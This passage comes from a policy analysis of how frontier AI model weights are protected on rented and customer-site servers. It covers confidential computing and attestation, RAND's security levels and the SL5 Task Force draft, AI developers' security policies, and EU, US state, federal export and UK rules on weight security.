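| Misusing queries | Bans resale and training on the answers | Lets approved software enforce a query cap | Copying abilities slowly or through many accounts |

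### Whether hardware removes trust or moves it

VentureBeat says Nvidia's Rubin platform lets customers verify cloud systems cryptographically instead of relying on the provider's contractual promises. Cohere calls its protection "verifiable, not just contractual". Both are right that the owner can now check which software a machine started and whether its protections were on, which it previously had to take on trust.

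But someone has to vouch for the evidence, and Cohere's list of what its customers must trust includes the processor maker's hardware and firmware, Nvidia's hardware and firmware, and Intel's attestation service. Customers can check that service with a second one, but it also belongs to Intel. Cohere acknowledges that some of the firmware is closed, so customers can use attestation to confirm that it is a genuine, known version but cannot inspect what it does.

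Gu and colleagues call Nvidia's confidential mode a major step forward but say that its proprietary parts hinder security analysis. They intercepted traffic between the processor and GPU and found, for example, that the two encrypt the contents of their control messages but not the data that organises the message queue. This does not show that weights can leak, but an owner should not have to depend on outside researchers to learn such details.

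Hardware therefore shifts a good deal of trust from operators to chip makers. This can still be a large improvement, because a chip maker usually has no access to the encrypted weights or the building and would have to work with someone who has it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an operator tries to steal the weights, and a 1% chance that the chip maker would help. If the two are independent, the chance each year of a theft that needs both is 2% × 1%, or 0.02%.

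However, the operator may be able to steal the weights without the chip maker's help. If one in five operators willing to steal would also attack the hardware successfully, the chance of a physical theft is 2% × 20%, or 0.4% a year, which is a fifth of the original risk but 20 times the risk of collusion. At a customer's site, where the thief has the server to itself, four in five might succeed, which would make the risk 1.6%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that who guards the building usually matters more than whether the chip maker is honest.

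The calculation changes if one government can give orders to both the operator and the chip maker, because the two chances are then no longer independent. A failure at the chip maker also affects far more people, since a false certificate from Intel could deceive any KMS that accepts Intel's chips, while a cloud company that breaks its contract endangers only the weights in its own data centres. An owner can limit this danger by running different models on hardware from two makers. Running the same model on both would let a thief choose whichever was easier to break.

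## Confidential computing in security levels and developers' policies

An owner has to decide which attackers the weights should be safe from before deciding how far to trust an operator or a chip maker. RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. For each group, it described a security level that would probably stop them and listed the measures that level requires. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

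| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption in storage and on untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Stronger encryption, with the keys in a KMS |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Confidential computing and hardware limits on output |
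| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |

SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how high a priority the operation is for the attacker. A leading agency can run more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 operations. Thiergart and colleagues compare an SL5 operation to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

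### RAND's conditions for confidential computing

RAND lists confidential computing at SL4, qualified as "when available". In mid-2024, RAND considered GPU confidential computing too new for production use, but included it because the experts interviewed overwhelmingly agreed it was important. They agreed on little else at SL4. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

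Turning on a chip's confidential mode does not by itself meet RAND's description, because the TEE must also protect against physical attacks. RAND noted that existing GPU TEEs did not, and Nvidia still excludes such attacks from its threat model. Guards and cameras help, but RAND lists them as separate measures and wants the TEE itself to resist someone who gets past them.

RAND also wants the key that encrypts the weights to be generated inside the TEE and stored nowhere else. A KMS on the owner's machine, which is otherwise a good choice for rented servers, does not meet this condition. If 1,000 servers each generated their own key, the owner would need 1,000 differently encrypted copies of the 1-terabyte model, which would take up a petabyte of storage. A more practical design would put the KMS in a TEE and have it pass the key to other TEEs after checking their attestation. Pattern Labs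 and Anthropic read RAND's condition this way, although its wording does not mention passing keys between machines.

Finally, the TEE may run only signed code that the owner has specified in advance and had audited. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs the response. It must not be able to output the weights, the key or anything else that does not come directly from the model. Taken literally, this rules out crash dumps and most debugging logs. It also rules out fine-tuning and interpretability research, so an owner would have to do that work under other protections.

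Even a TEE that met all these conditions would meet only part of SL4's requirements. RAND calls for four independent security layers at that level and eight at SL5, each strong enough to protect the weights if all the others fail.

### Rented machines under RAND's levels

RAND accepts the guarded data centres of ordinary cloud companies at SL1 and SL2. At SL3, it wants any cloud network that stores weights to be reserved for sensitive data, for example Amazon's GovCloud rather than standard AWS. The servers must not be shared with other organisations, and no third-party service may have access to the weights.

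At SL4, the owner's hardware must have at least its own room, and nobody may bring a phone or laptop near it. Hardware must also limit how much data leaves, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year, or 50 gigabytes for the 1-terabyte model. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet these requirements, though a specialised one might. If RAND is right, a developer cannot reach SL4 by renting ordinary servers and turning on confidential computing.

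For SL5, RAND offers two ways to store the weights: on a network with no outside connection, or in a new kind of hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device like those banks use to guard cryptographic keys. The module would hold the weights themselves and perform only inference and limited fine-tuning. The hardware would enforce those limits, so an attacker who managed to sign malicious code still could not extract the weights.

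RAND expected developers to use these devices for every production model, including models at customers' sites, but knew of none that existed. It wrote that SL5 was not yet possible. The specification calls for an enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", which is apparently a mistake, because that US standard for cryptographic hardware has only four levels. RAND adds that the standard may not be sufficient and advises developers to consult national security agencies.

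RAND says that owners should use its lists only as a rough guide to how much protection a set of measures gives, not as a standard. An organisation may reach the same protection in another way, but it cannot make up for a serious gap in one area by spending more in another, because a thief needs only one route to the weights. A TEE does not help, for example, if a thief can take a forgotten copy from a poorly protected server.

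### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top security level into something engineers can build. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its March 2026 draft as an addition to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. They reproduce controls from the catalogue and add what SL5 requires. For example, NIST tells organisations to isolate whichever parts of their systems they choose, and the draft specifies the machines that handle the most valuable weights. Organisations with high security needs often use the catalogue already, so they can see what is new.

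The draft calls these isolated groups of machines "weight enclaves". Each is much larger than a TEE and may contain many servers, but the servers must all be in one building. Only tested and signed software may run there, and engineers may not write code interactively. AI models that conduct research can run their experiments elsewhere on the developer's internal network, away from the weights. Physical bandwidth limits cap how much data can leave the enclave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

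Under the draft, the accelerator in the enclave performs most of the functions that current systems leave to the main processor's TEE. The accelerator, not the host, controls which memory the host can read, a property that Nvidia's Blackwell lacks. It keeps its keys in a secure component that the host cannot reach, and it checks the identity of other accelerators before exchanging data with them. Every program it runs must be signed, including the small operations that make up a model's calculations. The owner tests a sample of chips on delivery to confirm that these features work.

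Tamper protection has to cover every place where the accelerator handles unencrypted data, including its memory and the cores that do the arithmetic. If someone opens the chip, it may erase the data it holds. Thiergart and colleagues want chip makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture too, since a hidden flaw added in the factory could bypass every other protection.

The buildings follow American rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and shielding blocks radio signals that might reveal what the machines are doing. Visitors pass through two interlocking doors. At least two people with the developer's highest internal clearance must be present, and they must escort everyone else, including outside companies' technicians. A data-centre operator could still own the building but could not send its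 own staff in alone.

These measures come first because they take the longest. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough to change software rules but not buildings or chips. If a new accelerator takes three years to design and manufacture, a developer that first asks for a security feature in 2028 would receive it in 2031, and could not add it to chips it had already bought.

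The draft is version 0.1, covers only part of what SL5 would need, and is not binding on anyone. Its contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the task force says that being listed does not imply endorsement. The developer's own security chief would certify each site, and Thiergart and colleagues say that how much assurance this self-certification provides is an open question.

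The draft is also less relevant to rented servers than RAND's report is. It covers training and internal use on a network with no outside connections, which could not include a machine that answers public requests. A developer could follow the draft for its most capable internal model and still need a separate plan for the weights it places in commercial clouds.

### Anthropic's policy since version 3.0

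Anthropic's policy has moved away from fixed requirements. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of model capability to required security measures. Version 3.0 replaced that policy in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates what the company plans to do itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to on its own.

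The most demanding security target is one that Anthropic recommends for the industry. It calls for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in creating new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. RAND lists confidential computing at that level, so the recommendation indirectly points to it, but "roughly" leaves room for other methods. For its own models, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 standard at the weapons threshold. For automated research, it plans "moonshot" security projects to defend against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched those projects and set more detailed goals for them. These are public goals that Anthropic grades itself on, not firm commitments.

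The recommendation on automated research has an exception. Anthropic says developers need not treat one another as threats to their weights if they are all subject to a credible safety regime. No such regime exists yet. If one did, the exception, read literally, might mean that a developer would not have to protect its weights from Google at all, because Google develops Gemini as well as hosting Claude.

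Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten notable controls that protected the weights at that time, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee, hardware login keys and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. Confidential computing is not among them, nor is it among the 17 groups of security measures that Anthropic planned in October 2024 for ASL-3. Neither list claims to be complete, so Anthropic may use the technology without saying so. The public evidence shows research on confidential computing but no requirement to use it.

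Most of the ten controls stop a thief who enters through an employee's laptop or a stolen password, but they do less against the company that owns the servers. The control that prevents anyone from saving weights outside approved storage relies on the cloud provider's own tools for enforcing policy. In February, Anthropic offered its most capable released model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. The report names physical attacks and compromised cloud infrastructure among the threats it considers, but does not specify which controls apply at which host. It also still excludes "sophisticated insiders", the wording behind the 2025 dispute over hosting.

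Anthropic published a newer risk report in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The blog ai.rud.is (2026) found that models' growing hacking ability had driven many of the report's changes, including some to the appendix on weight security. Yet Anthropic's policy sets no capability threshold for hacking. This omission is hard to justify in a policy that ties security to capability, because a model that is better at hacking gives thieves a stronger reason to steal its weights and could help them do it.

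Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request external reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. This is better than self-assessment alone, but reviewing a report does not necessarily involve inspecting the servers at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI

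OpenAI endorsed the technology early, in a May 2024 blog post. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed six security measures, the first of which was trusted computing for accelerators. OpenAI wanted GPUs that could prove they were genuine, and weights that stayed encrypted until they reached the GPU and that only chosen GPUs could decrypt. The post called for research and investment but did not commit OpenAI to a date.

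Chip makers have since delivered part of what OpenAI proposed. Nvidia's GPUs can prove their identity, but systems with Intel or AMD processors still decrypt the weights before they reach the GPU. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that its production weights have the proposed protection.

OpenAI's binding rules were more general. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required security controls for models that reached its "High" capability threshold. It described these broadly, as layered defences, restricted access and independent audits. It did not require confidential computing or set a separate standard for outside hosts. An internal advisory group reviewed whether the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision.

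In the first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the highest security level called for keeping weights only in TPUs with capabilities like those of confidential computing. Google's TPUs still could not meet that level in October 2025. The February 2025 version instead recommended security in line with RAND's levels, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Google specified that it meant RAND's general principles and not the lists of measures, so the framework no longer implied a requirement for confidential computing. Google owns most of the machines that run Gemini, so outside hosting is a smaller problem for it, except when Gemini runs at customers' sites.

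In its 2025 risk framework, SpaceXAI, then called xAI, promised enough security to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. It defined this standard only by the type of attacker, without naming the technology it would use, and left itself to judge whether it had met the standard. If Nvidia's account of SpaceXAI's customer sites is right, a developer may use confidential computing without promising it in a policy.

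These policies change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. A model owner or customer who relies on a policy should therefore check its date and get any promise that matters to them written into a contract.

### Naming a technology or naming an attacker

A rule that requires confidential computing is fairly easy to check, because an auditor can ask for attestation records from every server and find the ones that ran without protection. But a developer can pass that check with poor security, for example by letting one administrator change the key-release policy or by accepting AMD's vulnerable Milan processors. The rule may also exclude a good chip that protects weights in another way, or become outdated when someone publishes a new attack. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its fixed lists of controls, which it called "overly rigid".

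A rule that specifies which attackers a developer must stop avoids some of these problems. Suppose the rule covers corporate espionage teams. If a $1,000 device then makes a TEE easier to break, the developer has to respond even though its equipment has not changed. But it is hard to prove that the developer can stop these attackers. If it hires a team to attempt ten thefts and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, all ten will still fail 35% of the time. The test also provides little evidence about whether the developer could stop a state with 1,000 specialists, because no company can hire a comparable team.

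A security policy's requirements also depend on how the developer defines the attacker. A promise to stop "most non-state attackers" may or may not cover a cloud company's own staff. If the policy does not specify whether the host counts as an attacker, the developer can rent machines from anyone and still claim to comply.

The SL5 draft suggests a more useful form of rule, because it combines a named attacker with properties engineers can test. Thiergart and colleagues require that the host be unable to read the accelerator's memory, even with full administrative access, and that the accelerator reject unsigned code. An inspector can test both on a sample machine. Because the draft does not require a particular company's confidential mode, a chip maker can use any design that passes.

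A developer could apply this approach to rented servers by publishing a short statement for each type of host. In it, the developer would state whether the host's administrators, technicians and management count as attackers, which tested properties stop each group, and who did the testing. The developer need not reveal server locations or alarm details. None of the four developers' policies described here includes this information, so customers and governments cannot tell from them whether the weights in a given cloud are protected from the company that runs it.

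## How current laws and government rules treat weight security

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires confidential computing. A voluntary European code comes closest, since it names attested trusted execution environments (TEEs) but lets developers use something else. The binding laws either set a general duty to protect a model or require developers to publish how they protect it.

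| Rule | Force | Names confidential computing? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding since August 2025 | No | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes, "as appropriate" | European Commission, mainly from developers' own reports |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | No | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | No | State officials |
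| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, mostly from January 2028 | No | Independent auditors and the attorney general |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not in press accounts | Outside auditors |
| US export licences for advanced chips | Binding on the licence holder | Terms mostly unpublished | US Commerce Department |
| NIST and UK guidance | Voluntary | Some documents explain it | Nobody |

### Which models the laws cover

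The AI laws apply to models trained with a great deal of computing, however large or small the file of weights is. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains the 1-terabyte, trillion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations if the model uses every parameter for every token, but only about 9 × 10²⁴ if it uses 50 billion parameters at a time, as a model built from many "experts" might.

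EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models too. California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The first version of the 1-terabyte model is above both thresholds and the second is below both, although a thief would have to copy the same amount of data to steal either one.

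Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today and analysts expect about 30 by 2027. In California and Illinois, the heaviest duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators wrote these laws to prevent disasters rather than to protect investments, so a smaller company could spend $100 million on a model and put it on a rented server without any state law requiring it to explain how it protects the weights.

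### The EU's cybersecurity duty

Article 55 of the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and for the model's physical infrastructure (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*), but the Act does not define "adequate". Recital 115 mentions model theft and suggests securing weights and servers with technical and physical access controls (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 115*). Recitals, the Act's introductory notes, help courts interpret the law but create no duties of their own.

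Under the AI Act, a model's "provider" is the company that develops it and puts it on the market, so this duty falls on the model owner, not the infrastructure provider. Renting machines does not obviously remove the duty, because Article 55 covers the model's physical infrastructure and does not specify who must own it. A developer that runs its model in someone else's building therefore has to obtain adequate protection there through its contract, its technology or both.

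The EU's NIS2 directive, a general cybersecurity law, separately requires cloud companies and data-centre operators to manage risks to their own systems and report serious incidents. It has no provisions specific to model weights and does not require TEEs.

The developer also bears most of the financial risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million for inadequate security. If a careless cloud company caused a leak, the developer might recover only a year's hosting fees under standard terms like Amazon's, which were $20 million in the earlier example. This gives developers a good reason to want protection that does not depend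 on how careful the host is.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes the code as voluntary and notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. SpaceXAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed as developers of their own models, so their commitments do not cover models they host for others.

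*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists measures for protecting unreleased weights. To prevent unauthorised access to weights in use, it lists "implementing confidential computing as appropriate, using hardware-based, and attested trusted execution environments". The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for reducing systemic risk.

A developer that does not use TEEs can still comply with the Code, either by arguing that TEEs are not appropriate in its case or by using another measure that achieves the same objective and justifying that choice to the Commission's AI Office. Either argument may be reasonable for a model on the developer's own guarded servers, but both are much harder to make for a model in a customer's server room. The Code does not distinguish between the two settings, so the AI Office must decide how much it matters who hosts the model.

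Several other measures bear on rented machines:

- The developer keeps a register of every device and location that stores the weights. This would reveal the forgotten copies that a TEE cannot protect.
- It encrypts stored weights with at least 256-bit security and keeps the keys on a TPM. An owner who keeps the wrapping key in some other kind of secure device would have to justify the difference, even if the device is better.
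- It decrypts the weights only into memory that loses its contents without power, which rules out writing them to a crash file.
- It limits who can enter the data centre and has someone inspect the site regularly for unauthorised people and devices.

Regular inspection is the measure most relevant to attacks like TEE.fail. Together, the TEE and the inspections come close to what a careful owner would want from a third-party host, but a developer may replace any of these measures with an alternative.

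### Whether the host counts as an attacker

Signatories also specify, in a "Security Goal", which attackers their security should stop. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the target organisation. This definition closely follows RAND's description of the attackers that SL3 should stop.

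A cloud company's own espionage team does not fit that definition well, because the company already has access to the machines. The team might instead count as an insider threat, since the Code defines insiders by their access to "sensitive organisational resources" and does not require them to work for the developer. But the Code's examples are senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and spies who have infiltrated the organisation. The argument between Habryka and Karnofsky over Anthropic's policy could therefore recur under the Code.

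The Code also requires developers to consider "other expected threat actors". A host that holds the complete weights seems an obvious one, but a developer that thinks its host is harmless could leave the host out. The AI Office could resolve this ambiguity by asking every signatory whether its Security Goal includes the host's technicians, administrators and management.

The word "unreleased" could also cause confusion. The better reading is that weights stay unreleased until anyone can download them, because the Code's overall security commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. But a developer might say that it has released a model once customers can use it online. Under that reading, the measures for unreleased weights would stop applying just as the model moves to rented clouds.

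That commitment exempts any model less capable than at least one model that the public can download. If someone already offers a stronger model for free, stealing the weaker one adds little danger to the public, though its owner may still lose a lot of money. Article 55 itself contains no such exemption. The Code doesn't explain how to compare a model that is better at programming with one that is better at biology.

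### How the Commission checks

A signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must describe the Security Goal and every security measure, explain how the measures meet the goal, and justify any departures from the Code's list. It must also explain how far the measures match outside guidance such as RAND's report. For their most capable models, signatories normally update the report at least every six months.

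The AI Office should know which signatories use TEEs, because signatories can redact the Office's copy only where national security law allows it. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove details that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets. A customer cannot use this system to find out whether a particular cloud company can read the weights.

Outside checks are weaker. The Code calls for independent security reviews if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, but the developer is the first to judge whether it is. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate a model, including through its source code, but does not mention entering a third party's data centre to open servers. Attestation records could fill part of this gap, but the Code does not require developers to submit them.

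If someone steals a model's weights, a developer that has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice should send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of the theft. This is more useful to the authorities than a rule that requires a report only after the thief causes harm. But the five days start only when the developer learns of the theft, and it may never find out if the host is responsible.

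On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set asked about security against physical, human and AI-related risks, and about outside evaluations. The Commission has not named the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The requests are legally binding, and misleading answers can lead to fines.

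By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their security. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups ask the Commission to go further. The groups object that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Their objection is strong for weights on rented machines, because the developer's declaration may itself depend on one from a cloud company.

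An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but left the duties for general-purpose models in force. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the power to fine developers of these models began on schedule.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover cybersecurity practices that secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A host's staff fall into one of these two groups, so a framework that covers only hackers and the developer's own employees is arguably incomplete. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, and a developer could satisfy this requirement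 by describing a contract and an audit report.

Under SB 53, a developer must follow the framework it publishes. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). If a developer wrote that its weights run only inside attested TEEs and then ran them on ordinary servers, it would be breaking the law. This means SB 53 can make a voluntary promise of confidential computing enforceable, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to keep the promise vague. Developers may redact the published version to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), so readers may not see the relevant part.

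SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include the theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that finds a copy of its model missing from a rented server, with no sign yet that anyone has used it, would have to report this under the EU's Code but probably not under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same model of published frameworks and incident reports, and gives oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Sources conflict on whether it requires an audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires one independent audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply, but Mondaq calls Illinois's audit requirement the first of its kind, which would be wrong if New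 York already had one.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large developers must publish a framework that includes the same item on unreleased weights that California requires, and must hire independent auditors every year to check that they comply (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*). The ban on materially false statements about a framework starts in January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full audit reports, and the public gets redacted summaries.

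Annual audits are the strongest check in any of the three state laws, but the auditor measures the developer against the developer's own framework. The auditor can check attestation records if the developer has promised to use TEEs in every rented cloud, but has little to test if the developer has promised only "industry-standard controls". TechNet, a technology industry group, complained during the debate that the law would make private auditors reach highly subjective conclusions. A specific promise about hardware would make at least this part of the audit more objective.

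None of the three laws imposes duties on a company merely for hosting someone else's model. Mondaq interprets them as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press and others described commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no specific protection for weights. An auditor could examine hosting arrangements, but the accord is not legally binding, so a company could refuse.

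A separate executive order created a voluntary regime for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide how much training compute a model must use to be covered, according to Mondaq. Giving an intelligence agency that role suggests that the government sees these models partly as security assets, but the order does not require anyone to use a TEE.

### Exporting chips and weights

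The United States came closer to regulating weights on foreign machines in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. It also let approved data-centre operators import large numbers of advanced chips if they accepted security conditions.

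Those conditions covered the site, its staff, its suppliers and its computer systems. Operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. FedRAMP High draws its controls from NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue that the SL5 Task Force later extended. It requires strict limits on access and encryption in storage and in transit, but not TEEs, so an operator could have met it and still been technically able to read a customer's weights in memory.

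The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The licence requirements for advanced chips introduced in 2022 and 2023 remained, but the rule's specific control on model weights lapsed. Export law therefore went back to controlling chips much more tightly than model weights.

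The US government can attach security conditions to each chip licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. It said both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish the detailed terms. OpenAI had already announced plans to use a large G42 site in Abu Dhabi, so such conditions could determine how well an American developer's weights are protected there.

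Without seeing the licence terms, outsiders cannot tell whether they require confidential computing or mainly aim to keep the chips out of China. Protecting weights and preventing chip smuggling need different controls. Guards and inventories can confirm that no chip has left the building, but a technician inside could still copy the weights. A TEE makes that copying harder but does not stop a smuggler from removing an unused server.

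The current American AI export programme, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications to foreign buyers. Companies that propose a package must include measures to secure its models and systems, but the order does not specify which measures. A consortium could offer attested TEEs with keys held in the United States, which officials could favour, or it could propose ordinary cloud security.

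### Guidance from NIST and the UK

NIST has explained confidential computing but does not require it for AI weights. Its 2022 report on hardware-enabled security describes how TEEs isolate programs and virtual machines in cloud servers. Its 2024 guide to secure software development for generative AI advises developers to protect weights from unauthorised access and changes. Neither document specifies when a rented server needs a TEE.

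In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a draft guide on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The draft treats theft as one route to misuse and advises developers to consider who might try to steal a model and whether their security is good enough. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed that defence and intelligence agencies work with NIST and the Center to write technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Such standards could specify TEEs, outside inspection and who may hold the keys, but the plan itself sets no such requirements.

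The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, calls for proportionate protection of confidential weights but lets developers choose the method. UK law already puts general cybersecurity duties on cloud services, and a bill introduced in November 2025 proposed extending such duties to large data centres. Like the EU's NIS2, these rules cover the host's own systems, not the secrecy of a particular customer's model.

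The most concrete British advice on weights comes from guidance that the National Cyber Security Centre issued with the NSA and other allied agencies in April 2024. It recommends keeping weights in an isolated enclave or a hardware security module, and hardening every interface that can reach them. An ordinary hardware security module holds keys of a few dozen bytes, so it could protect the encryption key for the 1-terabyte model but would be too small to hold the weights themselves.

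The agencies wrote that advice for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else. A hospital could use it to keep outsiders away from a model in its server room, but the advice would not protect the developer from the hospital's own administrators.

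## Arguments for and against requiring confidential computing

Governments have mostly let model owners decide whether to use confidential computing. The main argument for requiring it is that theft of model weights can harm people who are not party to the hosting contract.

### Harm to people outside the contract

The usual economic argument for government action is that a safeguard can be worth its cost to society but not to the owner who would pay for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the theft of a model would cost its owner $100 million and other people $900 million, for example through cyberattacks that use the stolen model. If confidential computing costs $3 million a year and lowers the annual chance of theft by one percentage point, it prevents an average of $10 million in losses a year. Only $1 million of that would fall on the owner, who therefore has no financial reason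 to buy it.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) calls for public investment in security measures that companies cannot justify commercially. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society helped rank the priorities. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance but was not among the ten most cost-effective measures.

Three of the people who produced the ranking work at Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that the company may benefit from the paper's recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with this conflict in mind. The ranking is also not fully independent of RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, because RAND's Sella Nevo and Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, helped write both.

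Clinton argues more specifically that a leak would give attackers the bug-finding models that defenders rely on. He also warns that if people cannot rely on access to such models, "the world routes around us to open weights", which would be bad for Anthropic's business. His commercial interest does not reduce the danger, but the public-interest case is strong only for models well ahead of the best ones anyone can download.

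A requirement would also burden small developers more than large ones. The performance loss is a similar share of every developer's hosting bill, but the staff who run the key management service, review the loader and approve updates cost nearly as much for ten servers as for a thousand. If they cost $2 million a year, that is 10% of a $20 million hosting bill but four times a $500,000 bill.

Exempting low-revenue companies would spare them this cost but leave the public exposed, since a dangerous model stolen from a small company does as much harm as one stolen from a large company. It makes more sense to limit the rule to dangerous models and help small developers comply. Gekker and colleagues recommend building shared tools for key management and attestation, which would lower the fixed cost.

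### Evidence for auditors

In its response to a British government consultation, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) called contracts and cloud certifications "governance assurances not cryptographic guarantees". The Consortium's members sell confidential computing products, but the distinction is useful to an auditor. If a key management service releases keys 10,000 times in a year, once to an unauthorized machine, an auditor who samples 25 releases has a 0.25% chance of picking the bad one. With attestation records, a program can check all 10,000 against the owner's policy.

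An attestation policy can be public. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service whose published policy specifies the approved versions of the model, its standing instructions and the software that runs it, so outsiders can check what is running without seeing the weights.

Auditors and owners may read too much into a valid record. An attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key can produce reports that pass every cryptographic check. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) makes this point about the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE for releasing weights only to approved machines. The standard comes with 91 public tests, all of which use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU, so a company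 could truthfully report passing all of them without having tested any hardware. OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange separately on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel machines. It does not claim to have solved physical attacks and refers readers to the research on them.

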